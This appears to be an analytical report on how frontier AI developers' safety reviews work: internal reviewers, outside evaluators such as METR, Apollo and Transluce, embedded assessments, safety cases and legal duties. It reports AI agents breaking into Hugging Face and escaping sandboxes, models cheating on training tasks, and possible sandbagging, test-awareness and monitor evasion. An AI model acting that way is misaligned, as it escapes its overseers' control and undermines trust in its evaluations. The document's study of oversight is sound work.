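In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth AI safety level, including the warning signs it would test for, before it trained models that needed the third. Its release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, with third-level protections, was disputed. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that the company's policy by then contained general thresholds for the fourth level but no detailed tests for warning signs. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision, and the company noted that its current policy did define the thresholds. On that account, Anthropic did not overrule a reviewer, because it had removed the requirement before the release that would have breached it.

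Departing staff have made broader complaints. David Robinson complained about the pace of OpenAI's launches, and his view carries particular weight because he had long worked on the company's safety reports. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 over the risks of AI. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) reports that the company's alignment science lead agreed with him the next day. Coxon worked on pretraining, so he was not describing a failed safety review.

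*Încă un semnal de alarmă în privința Inteligenței Artificiale*, a Romanian news report from Știrile ProTV, describes a post by Joe Benton, who left an Anthropic safety team. Benton wrote that many safety researchers feel their companies are caught in a race, where stopping lets less conscientious rivals take their place and carrying on may help to cause enormous harm. A reviewer who believes this may never press for a halt, and management would then have no objection to overrule. Amodei's September essay calling for a slower pace appeared within days of these departures. He was not replying directly, but he largely accepted that companies need outside help to slow down.

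### Why the public record misleads

Public evidence of these teams' influence is skewed, because companies have every reason to announce their restraint, while concerns that staff settle quietly leave no public record. Anthropic's February rollback became public six months later, when the incidents gave the company a reason to describe its earlier efforts. Companies have probably made other such fixes that never became public.

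Suppose two companies each have staff who raise 50 serious concerns in a year. At the first, the staff get 45 of them fixed before launch, executives overrule four, and one leads to a delay. At the second, the staff get five fixed, executives overrule 44, and one leads to a delay. Each company announces its delay, so their public records look the same. Leaks would eventually reveal the difference, since 44 overruled objections create more unhappy employees than four, but a leak requires someone willing to risk a career or a lawsuit.

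It is also hard to tell whether a company is showing restraint when it announces that it has withheld a model. Anthropic decided not to release Model 2, but it told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it never intends to sell, so the decision may not have been a sacrifice. Mythos is a better candidate. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei said in October that Anthropic had held it back from February to June and had probably given up much of a lead of several months. But the size of that lead is the company's own estimate, and Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and new versions of Fable and Mythos during the autumn's calls for restraint.

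Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes does not, and is sometimes forced into a choice in ways that aren't obvious to outsiders. A shortage of computing power, a late data centre or a weak product could each cause a delay that a company might truthfully describe as giving it more time for safety work.

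Counting halts can also understate a team's influence. Training teams that expect a review may fix problems before the reviewers see them, so a strong assurance team may have few refusals on record.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that developers need "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" rather than ad hoc decisions to slow down. A company could make its delays verifiable by giving an outside auditor its training schedule in advance and a log that records each safety objection, who decided on it and what happened next. The auditor could then report how often reviewers had prevailed without revealing the company's plans.

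## What have outside reviewers found?

Outside reviewers have mostly agreed with Anthropic that its models posed little risk of catastrophe, though they questioned some of its reasoning. In November 2026, METR also doubted one of Anthropic's judgements about a capability threshold. Six independent reviewers were more critical of Google DeepMind's scheming safety case, finding only weak support for its most important claims. Also in November 2026, four outside organisations agreed to work inside OpenAI, on terms that critics consider too restrictive.

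### Six reviewers and one safety case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, published in April 2026, describes a review by people from City St George's, University of London, the nonprofit SaferAI and a taskforce run by Arcadia Impact. Each reviewer worked about one day a week for three months, or roughly four months of one person's time in total. Between them they knew safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and evaluations, but some had never worked on a safety case. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise the reviewers worked from public documents.

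The team first read the same material on safety cases and on Assurance 2.0, a method for writing and checking them. Each member then read Google DeepMind's case alone and listed concerns before the group discussed it. Two members each took one branch of the argument, looked for flaws in every step, and then criticised each other's work. The team also worked out for itself how a model used inside Google could cause severe harm. The reviewers recommend this order to future teams, because people who first hear a developer's or a colleague's view of the risks tend to think about them in the same way.

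The reviewers found that the Google DeepMind paper did not define "severe harm", so they chose their own threshold: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. The paper did not specify whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. It also did not specify what would make the case expire, although developers are likely to keep improving situational awareness because it makes products more useful.

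The most serious objection was to the first step of the argument, that only a model as stealthy as the most skilled humans could get past ordinary oversight and cause severe harm. The reviewers cited two accidents as counterexamples. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both cases, ordinary controls failed to stop a single harmful change, even though no stealth was involved.

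Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, so CrowdStrike is the stronger example. Although neither company was facing a saboteur, a saboteur could disguise a harmful change as an ordinary mistake, and controls that miss the mistake would probably miss the sabotage too. The reviewers' objection therefore weakens the first step considerably, even if it doesn't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could have carried out such sabotage.

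The second step claimed that the model lacked the necessary abilities. The reviewers asked whether the test results were more likely if this claim was true than if it was false. They found moderate support for the narrow claim that the model did badly on Google DeepMind's tasks, but weak support for the more important claim that it would lack the same abilities in real use. Support for the second claim was weak because the tests overlapped, the model might have underperformed on purpose, and a deployed version might have better tools or a longer memory.

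The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, to offset the writers' bias toward showing that it was safe. They also applied the standard for a real deployment decision to a document that may have been only research. Some of their complaints rely on rules of argument that Google DeepMind had not said it was following, and that one of the reviewers, Robin Bloomfield, helped to develop. Their points about the missing definitions and the CrowdStrike example do not depend on those rules. The reviewers praised the case as unusually explicit and thought its gaps reflected the state of the field. It is unclear whether Google DeepMind changed anything in response.

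The review team advises developers to give reviewers a description of the system, an analysis of the hazards and a frank account of the weakest parts of the argument. If some evidence must stay secret, the company should say that it exists and what role it plays, and show it to trusted reviewers where possible. The team had to reconstruct much of this material itself. With closer contact with the developer, it might have rejected the case early and asked for what was missing. Even a single round of review took nearly as long as the usual gap between a frontier developer's major releases.

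### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR had much better access when it reviewed Anthropic's pilot sabotage report. Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR agreed that the risk was very low, although its questions had exposed Anthropic staff's misunderstanding about training on written reasoning.

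METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 twice, first the version published on 11 February 2026 and then a revised text it received on 3 March. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence in the revised text generally clear but wanted more analysis in places. PulseAugur's machine-written summary, a weak source, lists two disagreements: the model might have recognised that it was being tested, which would weaken the alignment results, and some misbehaviour might have gone undetected.

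METR expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the March text. The same thing happened with the February risk report's section on automated research, for which METR published an original and an updated review in May. Anthropic was therefore revising its arguments while METR examined them. Some of the changes were probably responses to METR, though the revisions alone don't prove it.

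These reviews covered sabotage and automated research. They did not cover the biological weapons section of the February report, where Anthropic wrongly implied that its filters protected all traffic.

The clearest disagreement came on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. An early warning is useful only if the company notices it in time, so this is a criticism of Anthropic's internal judgement, even though both agreed that the risk was low.

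METR published a broader study on the same day. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's estimates ranged from about 1.3 to 3 times. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further than the review. In a post quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, she wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its policy.

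Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might help other companies speed up, but accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust its judgement as well as its honesty.

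METR reviewed several companies at once for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each company provided its most capable internal model and private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR gave each company a private report, and the companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose. METR plans to repeat the review periodically instead of waiting for new model releases.

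### Why outsiders want to work inside

A model can cause harm inside a company long before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began earlier in development. Testing a model alone also cannot reveal risks that depend on the company's procedures, such as the risk that its monitors miss some uses of a model.

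METR's investigation of that incident shows the limits of a short visit. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher from another nonprofit, had two days at OpenAI and were later invited back, for a total of six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

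In September, after the heads of several developers had promised to admit embedded evaluators, more than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted evaluators to have full editorial control, no other significant business with the company, and no payment that depended on their findings. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommended continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months. The next day, OpenAI published its own principles, which included time for a company to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

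### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman pledged on 12 September to give outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced four agreements that were more limited.

| Assessor | Subject | Time and staff | Notable limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months | Speaks freely only with employees OpenAI has approved |
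| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not published | One run; a second, broader study of monitoring still needs agreement |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Six weeks from early December | Cannot publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Not published | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

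Apollo will look for "subversion", by which it means a model undermining the methods that keep it, or its successors, aligned or under control. Mowshowitz quotes the four claims it will test:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
2. Strong evaluations and red teaming do not produce subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during use inside the company.
4. Reasoning behind it would be detectable.

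Together these four come close to the main claims of a safety case. Apollo's choice of the fourth matters because a clean record in tests and internal use means much less if a model can hide its reasoning. For the first stage, OpenAI will provide selected models, saved versions from training, training data, monitoring records and researchers who can explain them. Apollo plans two public reports, one on training and one on the other three claims.

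OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect what readers can conclude. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right as essential.

The rules on staff interviews are stricter. Apollo cannot publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can verify it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This makes Apollo a poor choice for staff who want to raise a concern without managers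 knowing. Staff may be especially cautious after the autumn dismissals.

Under Transluce's terms, OpenAI's board will receive more information than the public. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete report, and Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions directly to the committee. The committee will then have at least one source of evidence that does not come from management. Transluce is taking no payment and will publish which of its access requests OpenAI refused.

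### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

On the published terms, OpenAI's four outside assessors do not have the access an employee has. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Mowshowitz says none of the projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which he considers the main job of an embedded evaluator.

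Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers OpenAI fired, said he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access during his last week at the company. He said he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public pledge, and nobody had a good answer. He is in a dispute with OpenAI, but his account fits the terms the assessors have since published.

Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work for OpenAI. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined. Its work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but an assessor whose main readers are the people it is assessing would struggle to meet the conditions in the September letter.

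OpenAI said the pilots supported its commitments under the White House accord, in which it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz finds this plausible but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. OpenAI can satisfy the accord and still be obliged to provide the access Altman promised.

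The company also told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. Transluce and OpenAI plan a follow-up of about eight weeks, with broader access, in early 2027, which will be an early test of whether the pilots lead to anything more.

### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

Anthropic has come closer to meeting its own pledge. According to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report published by NDTV, six METR employees have had company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams since October. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model designs. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR may challenge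 the redactions in public. Reuters reports that in the negotiations before these terms were set, both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what reviewers could publish.

METR is the only evaluator with this access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report.

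The consulting firm Accenture is also an evaluator, through its AI business Faculty. Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. That could pay for far more testing than nonprofits can manage. But Accenture makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, and Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should be independent of the company they assess. A joint investment on this scale makes Accenture's independence harder to accept than METR's.

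Little has emerged yet about what the embedded programme has found. McCandlish said that METR's November study had begun well before the programme and was separate from it. The study is still a reason for caution about the new terms, because Anthropic kept most of the best evidence from the public without needing a veto.

### Do outsiders replace in-house staff?

Outside assessors depend on internal teams. Apollo can test whether training gave a model a reason to subvert its controls only if someone at OpenAI has kept the training records and can explain them. Transluce will examine evaluations that OpenAI's staff designed. Anthropic says the outside work does not change its responsibility for its models' safety, and OpenAI says the assessments complement its safety cases.

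Outside organizations can do some of the work of internal evaluators. Faculty, for example, will run tests and red teaming that Anthropic's employees could otherwise do. Replacing internal critics would be riskier, because Transluce will be at OpenAI for only six weeks and METR will examine one training run, while internal reviewers are there when the company starts the next one. But outsiders are better placed to question what everybody inside assumes, as METR did over Anthropic's training on written reasoning.

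No one seems to have published how much of a developer's staff time a review takes. Outside reviewers' time is easier to estimate. The Google DeepMind review took about four person-months, and Apollo's project would take 24 if all six people worked on it full time. If each of the six needed two hours of OpenAI employees' time every working day, which is a guess, the company would spend about 1,000 hours over four months, or roughly six months of one person's work. That total leaves out the time of staff who prepare secure computers, review redactions and decide whether to confirm what an employee said.

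A company can spend much less staff time on a review by offering less help. Google DeepMind probably spent very little time on the scheming review, but the reviewers used part of their four person-months to reconstruct information that its staff may already have had.

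## Did expected legal duties cause the hiring?

Expected laws probably led frontier developers to hire some lawyers and compliance staff and to publish new documents. There is much less evidence that the laws led them to hire people who write or challenge safety arguments. Anthropic began that work under its own policy in 2024, and OpenAI extended such work to training runs in the months after its agents broke into Hugging Face. No developer publishes dated hiring figures, so the evidence for each explanation comes from timing, job descriptions and comparisons between companies.

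### The argument for starting early

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) argued in August 2024 that it was "crucial to start now" on safety cases, although nobody could yet write a complete one for highly capable models. In *Safety cases at AISI*, it proposed that researchers first write sketches, which set out the argument and evidence that one safety method would need, with guesses where nobody has done the experiments. Even with guesses, a sketch would show which research was missing. AISI had begun this work with two frontier developers and expected many of the lessons to carry over to later models, though it accepted that experience with weaker models would be "helpful but insufficient".

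Buhl and colleagues gave companies similar advice that year. They thought companies would probably need to write safety cases to learn how to write good ones, and that a first attempt could spell out the arguments already implicit in system cards. They also advised companies to hire people with relevant expertise, assign roles and decide how to review the documents.

A company that tries to write a safety case is expected to find that some records are missing or that nobody can judge some of the evidence, hire or train people to fill the gaps, and then write a better safety case next time. Anthropic's pilot sabotage report fits the start of this sequence, because writing it revealed practical problems that the company could then fix, but no law required the report.

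Like AISI, Buhl and colleagues based their advice on the value of practice, which does not depend on a legal duty. They suggested that regulators might want to wait until they could state their expectations of developers more clearly, and warned decision-makers not to rely on early safety cases. One cautious option was to require developers to submit safety cases without giving the regulator power to punish them or restrict a release. The regulator would learn to read the documents and could gain enforcement powers later. In *Safety Cases*, Hilton, Buhl and colleagues explained how the method could support the voluntary Seoul commitments.

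The argument for a legal duty also holds that a deadline would make every developer practise, including those that would not otherwise bother. It assumes that a company would learn as much from writing a poor safety case under compulsion as by choice, which nobody has tested on AI developers. The method was still immature when AISI returned to it after most of the company frameworks had appeared. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, thought that safety cases were most useful for decisions inside companies, and that nobody could yet write a full and correct one.

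Companies can also gain skills by hiring people who already have them. Tomek Korbak, who wrote the *Safety Cases* paper with Hilton, Buhl and Geoffrey Irving, later worked at OpenAI. Hiring him gave OpenAI someone who had thought hard about safety cases, whatever the law required. OpenAI lost that expertise when it fired him in autumn 2026.

### The argument that companies respond with paperwork

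Sceptics expect a company to meet a legal duty in the cheapest way that satisfies the regulator. Its lawyers can describe existing practice under the law's headings without anyone having to check whether the safety argument is right. A regulator can easily prove that a document is missing or contains a false statement, but it is much harder to prove that an argument is weak. A company therefore has more reason to worry about the wording than about the reasoning.

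Researchers recommend safety cases for AI largely because other industries have used them successfully. Feakins and colleagues worry that this record won't support the recommendation if AI developers borrow the name but not the methods. On this view, early practice might make staff better at defending finished models instead of teaching them to make safer ones.

Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident, doubts that safety cases help at all. Feakins and colleagues report his view that the method has bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. People whose job is to argue that a model is safe may stop looking for reasons to think it isn't. Feakins and colleagues reply that a properly made safety case gathers evidence about risk throughout development, so a company does not have to choose between making a safety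 case and collecting evidence.

Buhl and colleagues agree with the sceptics that some inadequate safety cases would pass, because reviewing them takes judgement, and that regulators might come to depend on companies for their knowledge of safety practices. But they point out that detailed rules have a similar weakness, since a company that has followed every rule has no incentive to do more.

### Five possible causes

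Each side could be right about different companies, and expected legal duties are only one of the likely causes of hiring. The table lists what we would expect to see if each cause were the main one.

| Possible cause | When hiring would rise | Which staff | Which companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected law | As bills and drafts gained support, and before they took effect | Lawyers, compliance staff and report writers, plus evaluators and assurance staff where the EU code applies | All the companies a law covers, at about the same time |
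| The company's own framework | After each new version | People to fill the roles the policy creates, such as writers and reviewers | Only those with detailed frameworks |
| Models crossing capability thresholds | Shortly before or after a crossing | Weapons and cybersecurity experts, safeguard builders, people able to argue that safeguards work | Those with the strongest models first |
| Incidents | In the following weeks and months | Security and monitoring engineers, investigators, reviewers of whatever failed | The company that had the incident, then its rivals |
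| Customers or investors | Around large contracts or a share sale | Staff for security certificates, customer questions and financial controls | Those selling to businesses or preparing to list their shares |

The causes also influence one another. A company may write a framework because it expects a law, and lawmakers may then base the law on the framework. Incidents can increase support for regulation. On 9 September 2026, after several of its agents had got out of control, OpenAI called for binding national rules. Its chief global affairs officer made the case in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). According to *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, the company now supported some California bills it had not endorsed before, and gave the recent jump in capabilities as its reason. OpenAI and Anthropic were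 also preparing to go public at the time. Any of the five causes could explain why a company hired a reviewer that month.

### Anthropic hired before the laws took effect

Anthropic advertised its Safety Cases Manager post before there was any binding law aimed at frontier developers. The advert dates from about spring 2024, judging by its references to the policy Anthropic had published "last summer" and the six months of work since. The first legal duties aimed at these developers, in the EU's AI Act, applied from August 2025.

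This means no law in force caused the hiring, but an expected one could have. European negotiators had agreed the main terms of the AI Act in December 2023, and California's SB 1047 was introduced in February 2024. In the advert, Anthropic said the new team would help "inform regulation" and that the company wanted to show its measures could work as "possible standards". Anthropic was therefore thinking about the law, though mainly as something it could influence.

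The advertised duties were mostly managing safeguard projects, and they came from Anthropic's own framework. Expected laws are a much less direct explanation, since no bill at the time called for such a post.

The Alignment Stress-Testing team, announced in January 2024, is better evidence than the advert because its members did review safety work. It is hard to name any law, in force or proposed, that would have required such a team. The simplest explanation is that Anthropic wanted to find faults in its own methods. Its framework gave the team a formal role later in 2024.

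### OpenAI adopted safety cases after an incident

OpenAI published its guidelines on safety cases for training on 28 September 2026, about ten weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. The timing alone does not show why OpenAI published the guidelines, because several other events also came shortly before. Illinois passed its law in July, the European Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, and OpenAI said on 1 September that Astra met its Critical threshold. On 20 September, OpenAI halted training again after another agent got past its internet restrictions.

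The content of the guidelines fits the incidents best. They deal with agents escaping from sandboxes, models cheating on training tasks, and unanswered alerts, which are close to what had gone wrong at OpenAI. A document written mainly for regulators would more likely have covered the risks named in the law, such as biological weapons and manipulation.

OpenAI dates its stronger safeguards from the Hugging Face incident. But Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in August the company also called its new measures part of a general tightening of standards as models improve. OpenAI also cited "rapid progress in our internal research" as one reason for added urgency. A company has some reason to play down an embarrassing incident as a cause, but more capable models make such incidents more likely, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

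None of this is direct evidence of hiring. OpenAI is known to have changed its procedures and given existing executives new duties, but it could have done both without recruiting anyone.

### Companies under the same laws differ

California's law probably covers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, but their assurance arrangements differ, which suggests that the law is not the main reason for assurance teams. Anthropic has named writers and reviewers and gives the reviewers' criticism to its board. Meta has a named risk director, and xAI has not identified anyone who decides whether a model is safe enough.

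The EU code is a harder test of whether expected legal duties caused the hiring, because its safety chapter goes into the most detail about staff. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the code, while xAI signed the safety chapter. Yet Meta has since published a clearer account than xAI of who is responsible for frontier risk.

The differences existed before California's law took effect. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's framework highest overall, at 34%, and that of the Canadian developer Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. The gap between best and typical practice was widest for risk governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. The median there was 20%, but a company that matched its peers' best practice on every point would have scored 75%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance methods from other industries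 more easily than methods for measuring AI risk. If so, most companies had left the easier work undone, even though they had known for months that the laws were coming. However, these scores rate the companies' documents and don't measure their staffing.

The law seems to have affected what companies publish. xAI dated one of its frameworks the day before California's law took effect. In the June 2026 version, xAI promised "ongoing legal and compliance reviews", a phrase OpenAI had used in its own legal framework about five weeks earlier. Anthropic's advert for a compliance officer in Dublin named the European and Californian rules, which is about as direct as public evidence of a legal cause is likely to be.

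These differences count against a strong effect from the current laws, but they do not show that a stricter law would fail. California law does not require an assurance team, so a company without one may be fully compliant. The Illinois audits cover the authority of senior safety staff, but their effects will be visible only after 2028.

### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the most detailed public example of a company adapting its safety work to the law. OpenAI wrote it to meet the "baseline legal requirements" of frontier AI laws and published it on 28 May 2026, nearly five months after California's law took effect and two months before the Commission could enforce the European duties. It serves as the published framework that California requires and, in Europe, as the public summary of a longer document, so the AI Office may know more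 than the public about how OpenAI organises the work.

The voluntary Preparedness Framework remains in force beside it. The main differences are these:

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | OpenAI's own approach to the most serious risks | An account of how OpenAI's practices meet Californian and EU rules |
| Scale of harm | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
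| Subjects | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control |
| Levels | High and Critical | Three tiers for each subject except manipulation |
| Rule at the highest level | Halt development until adequate safeguards are specified | No equivalent rule |
| Who runs the process for changes | Safety Advisory Group advises, leadership decides | The legal department |

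The three tiers closely resemble the thresholds in the voluntary framework. For biological and chemical weapons, a Tier 1 model offers little more help than a search engine. A Tier 2 model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. A Tier 3 model could help an expert develop a dangerous new one, or complete the whole process without human help. For loss of control, a Tier 2 model can reliably evade monitors, including those that read its written reasoning. OpenAI calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory.

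Before release, OpenAI staff run automated tests on each covered model. Low scores help to rule out a higher tier. High scores show only that the model may have reached one, so OpenAI then also considers other evidence, such as attacks on the model by human experts. It treats the results of one round of testing as a minimum estimate of what the model can do, since users may later find better tools or prompts. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out.

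OpenAI must then write down why it accepts the remaining risk and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that justification. This requirement closely follows the wording of the EU code and is the nearest the document comes to a safety case. The document does not use that term, although OpenAI adopted it for training runs four months later. The justification draws on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations and on outside experts "as available and appropriate", so OpenAI can go ahead without the experts.

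The rest of the document shows the influence of lawyers more clearly. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance in California, and OpenAI Ireland Limited, whose board oversees risk for EU purposes, is responsible in the EU. The general counsel is among those who may propose updates. OpenAI must assess every 12 months whether the framework is adequate. If it finds that it has broken the EU code, it must draw up a plan to fix the breach.

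These provisions establish who is liable and who keeps the document up to date, but not who challenges the safety argument. OpenAI promises legal and compliance reviews to make sure that its risk staff follow the framework, but it mentions no internal audit function and uses "assurance" only for the testing of its computer security. The longer European version may be more specific. OpenAI refers readers to an appendix of the voluntary framework for details of how it decides on a release.

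The two documents support the sceptics on one important point, which is that the law did not create OpenAI's safety reviews. The company already had a Preparedness team, a Safety Advisory Group and a written framework by December 2023. OpenAI said in its announcement that the new document applied "relevant parts" of its existing approach to particular regulations.

But the legal framework also changed OpenAI's policy. OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion as a separate danger in 2025, and the EU code brought back a similar subject, harmful manipulation, which OpenAI then had to address. This has not yet produced an established test. OpenAI says its approach is still exploratory and that monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than testing beforehand. The annual assessments and reports also create recurring work, some of which needs technical staff.

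Having two documents is also not in itself a sign of bad faith. Anthropic has a separate legal framework too, and it publishes more of its internal criticism than any other developer. Legal definitions vary between places, and a company that made its own policy fit them might weaken it. Having two documents does give companies a reason to put their boldest promises in the one that no regulator enforces. Neither document shows how many people OpenAI hired because of the law, or whether the Preparedness Framework would have lasted this long if no law had been expected.

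### Equal opportunity offices and privacy officers

Lauren Edelman's *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992) used a survey of 346 American organisations to examine how employers responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination at work but said little about how to comply. Many employers set up equal opportunity offices and wrote anti-discrimination rules. Edelman argued that these were visible symbols of compliance, which spread from one organisation to another and left managers a good deal of control over what compliance meant.

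She thought that even a symbolic office could be useful, because its staff may adopt the law's aims as their own and press for changes that the employer never intended. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly (2006) found some support for this in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, which followed 708 American workplaces from 1971 to 2002. Employers that made somebody responsible for diversity, such as a committee or dedicated staff, saw broader gains for women and minorities in management than those that relied on training managers to be less biased. Making somebody responsible for frontier risk may therefore matter more than the text of the framework.

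AI developers are in a similar position to employers in the 1960s. California requires them to describe "internal governance practices" without specifying any. The phrase shared by OpenAI's and xAI's documents is the kind of convergence Edelman would have expected, though shared legal advice could also explain it.

Evidence about privacy is more encouraging. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan (2011), in *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, interviewed nine chief privacy officers whom others in the field considered leaders. American privacy law was patchy, and a company could have met it by posting a notice on its website. But the officers said they treated privacy as a risk for the whole company and helped design products before launch.

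They gave several reasons. The Federal Trade Commission could punish "unfair or deceptive" conduct, and companies could not easily predict what it would object to next. State laws made companies tell people when their data had leaked, which exposed failures even at companies with good paperwork. Privacy officers had also become a profession whose members learned from one another. In a later book, *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), Bamberger and Mulligan compared the United States with four European countries. They found the strongest practices in the United States and Germany, while companies in France and Spain, which had more detailed rules, focused more on showing compliance.

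Bamberger and Mulligan chose respected officers and relied on what those officers said about their own work, so they probably saw the profession at its best. Still, their findings suggest why vague laws can have different effects. A compliance office is more likely to do real work if failures become public and the regulator can keep raising its expectations.

Frontier AI has only some of these conditions. California's incident reports go to the state, not to the people affected, which puts less pressure on a company than a public notice would. A profession may be forming, since Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a joint standards body by early 2027. Companies that write their own standards could agree to raise them or to keep them low.

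### The Nimrod safety case

The loss of an RAF Nimrod shows how badly a compulsory safety case can fail. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, and all 14 people on board died. The Ministry of Defence and its contractor BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod fleet between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ as independent adviser.

Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case had missed the key dangers and that a careful one would have prevented the disaster. People on the project assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for about 30 years, so writing the safety case became a paperwork exercise. BAE left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified" but gave the ministry the impression that it had finished the work, and the independent adviser did not prevent this.

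This is the strongest evidence against the idea that compulsory practice builds skill. The ministry's rules required a safety case, experienced engineers worked on it for years, and an outside firm was there to check it. It is a single case, though, and an old aircraft with a long service record is in some ways the opposite of a new AI model. But in both cases it is tempting to rely on a clean record. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report gave more weight to past experience than its first one had, and past experience is least informative about the next model's new abilities.

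Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but recommended making them shorter, easier to use and "home-grown", meaning written by people who know the system. That is an argument for employing permanent in-house staff rather than buying the document from a consultant.

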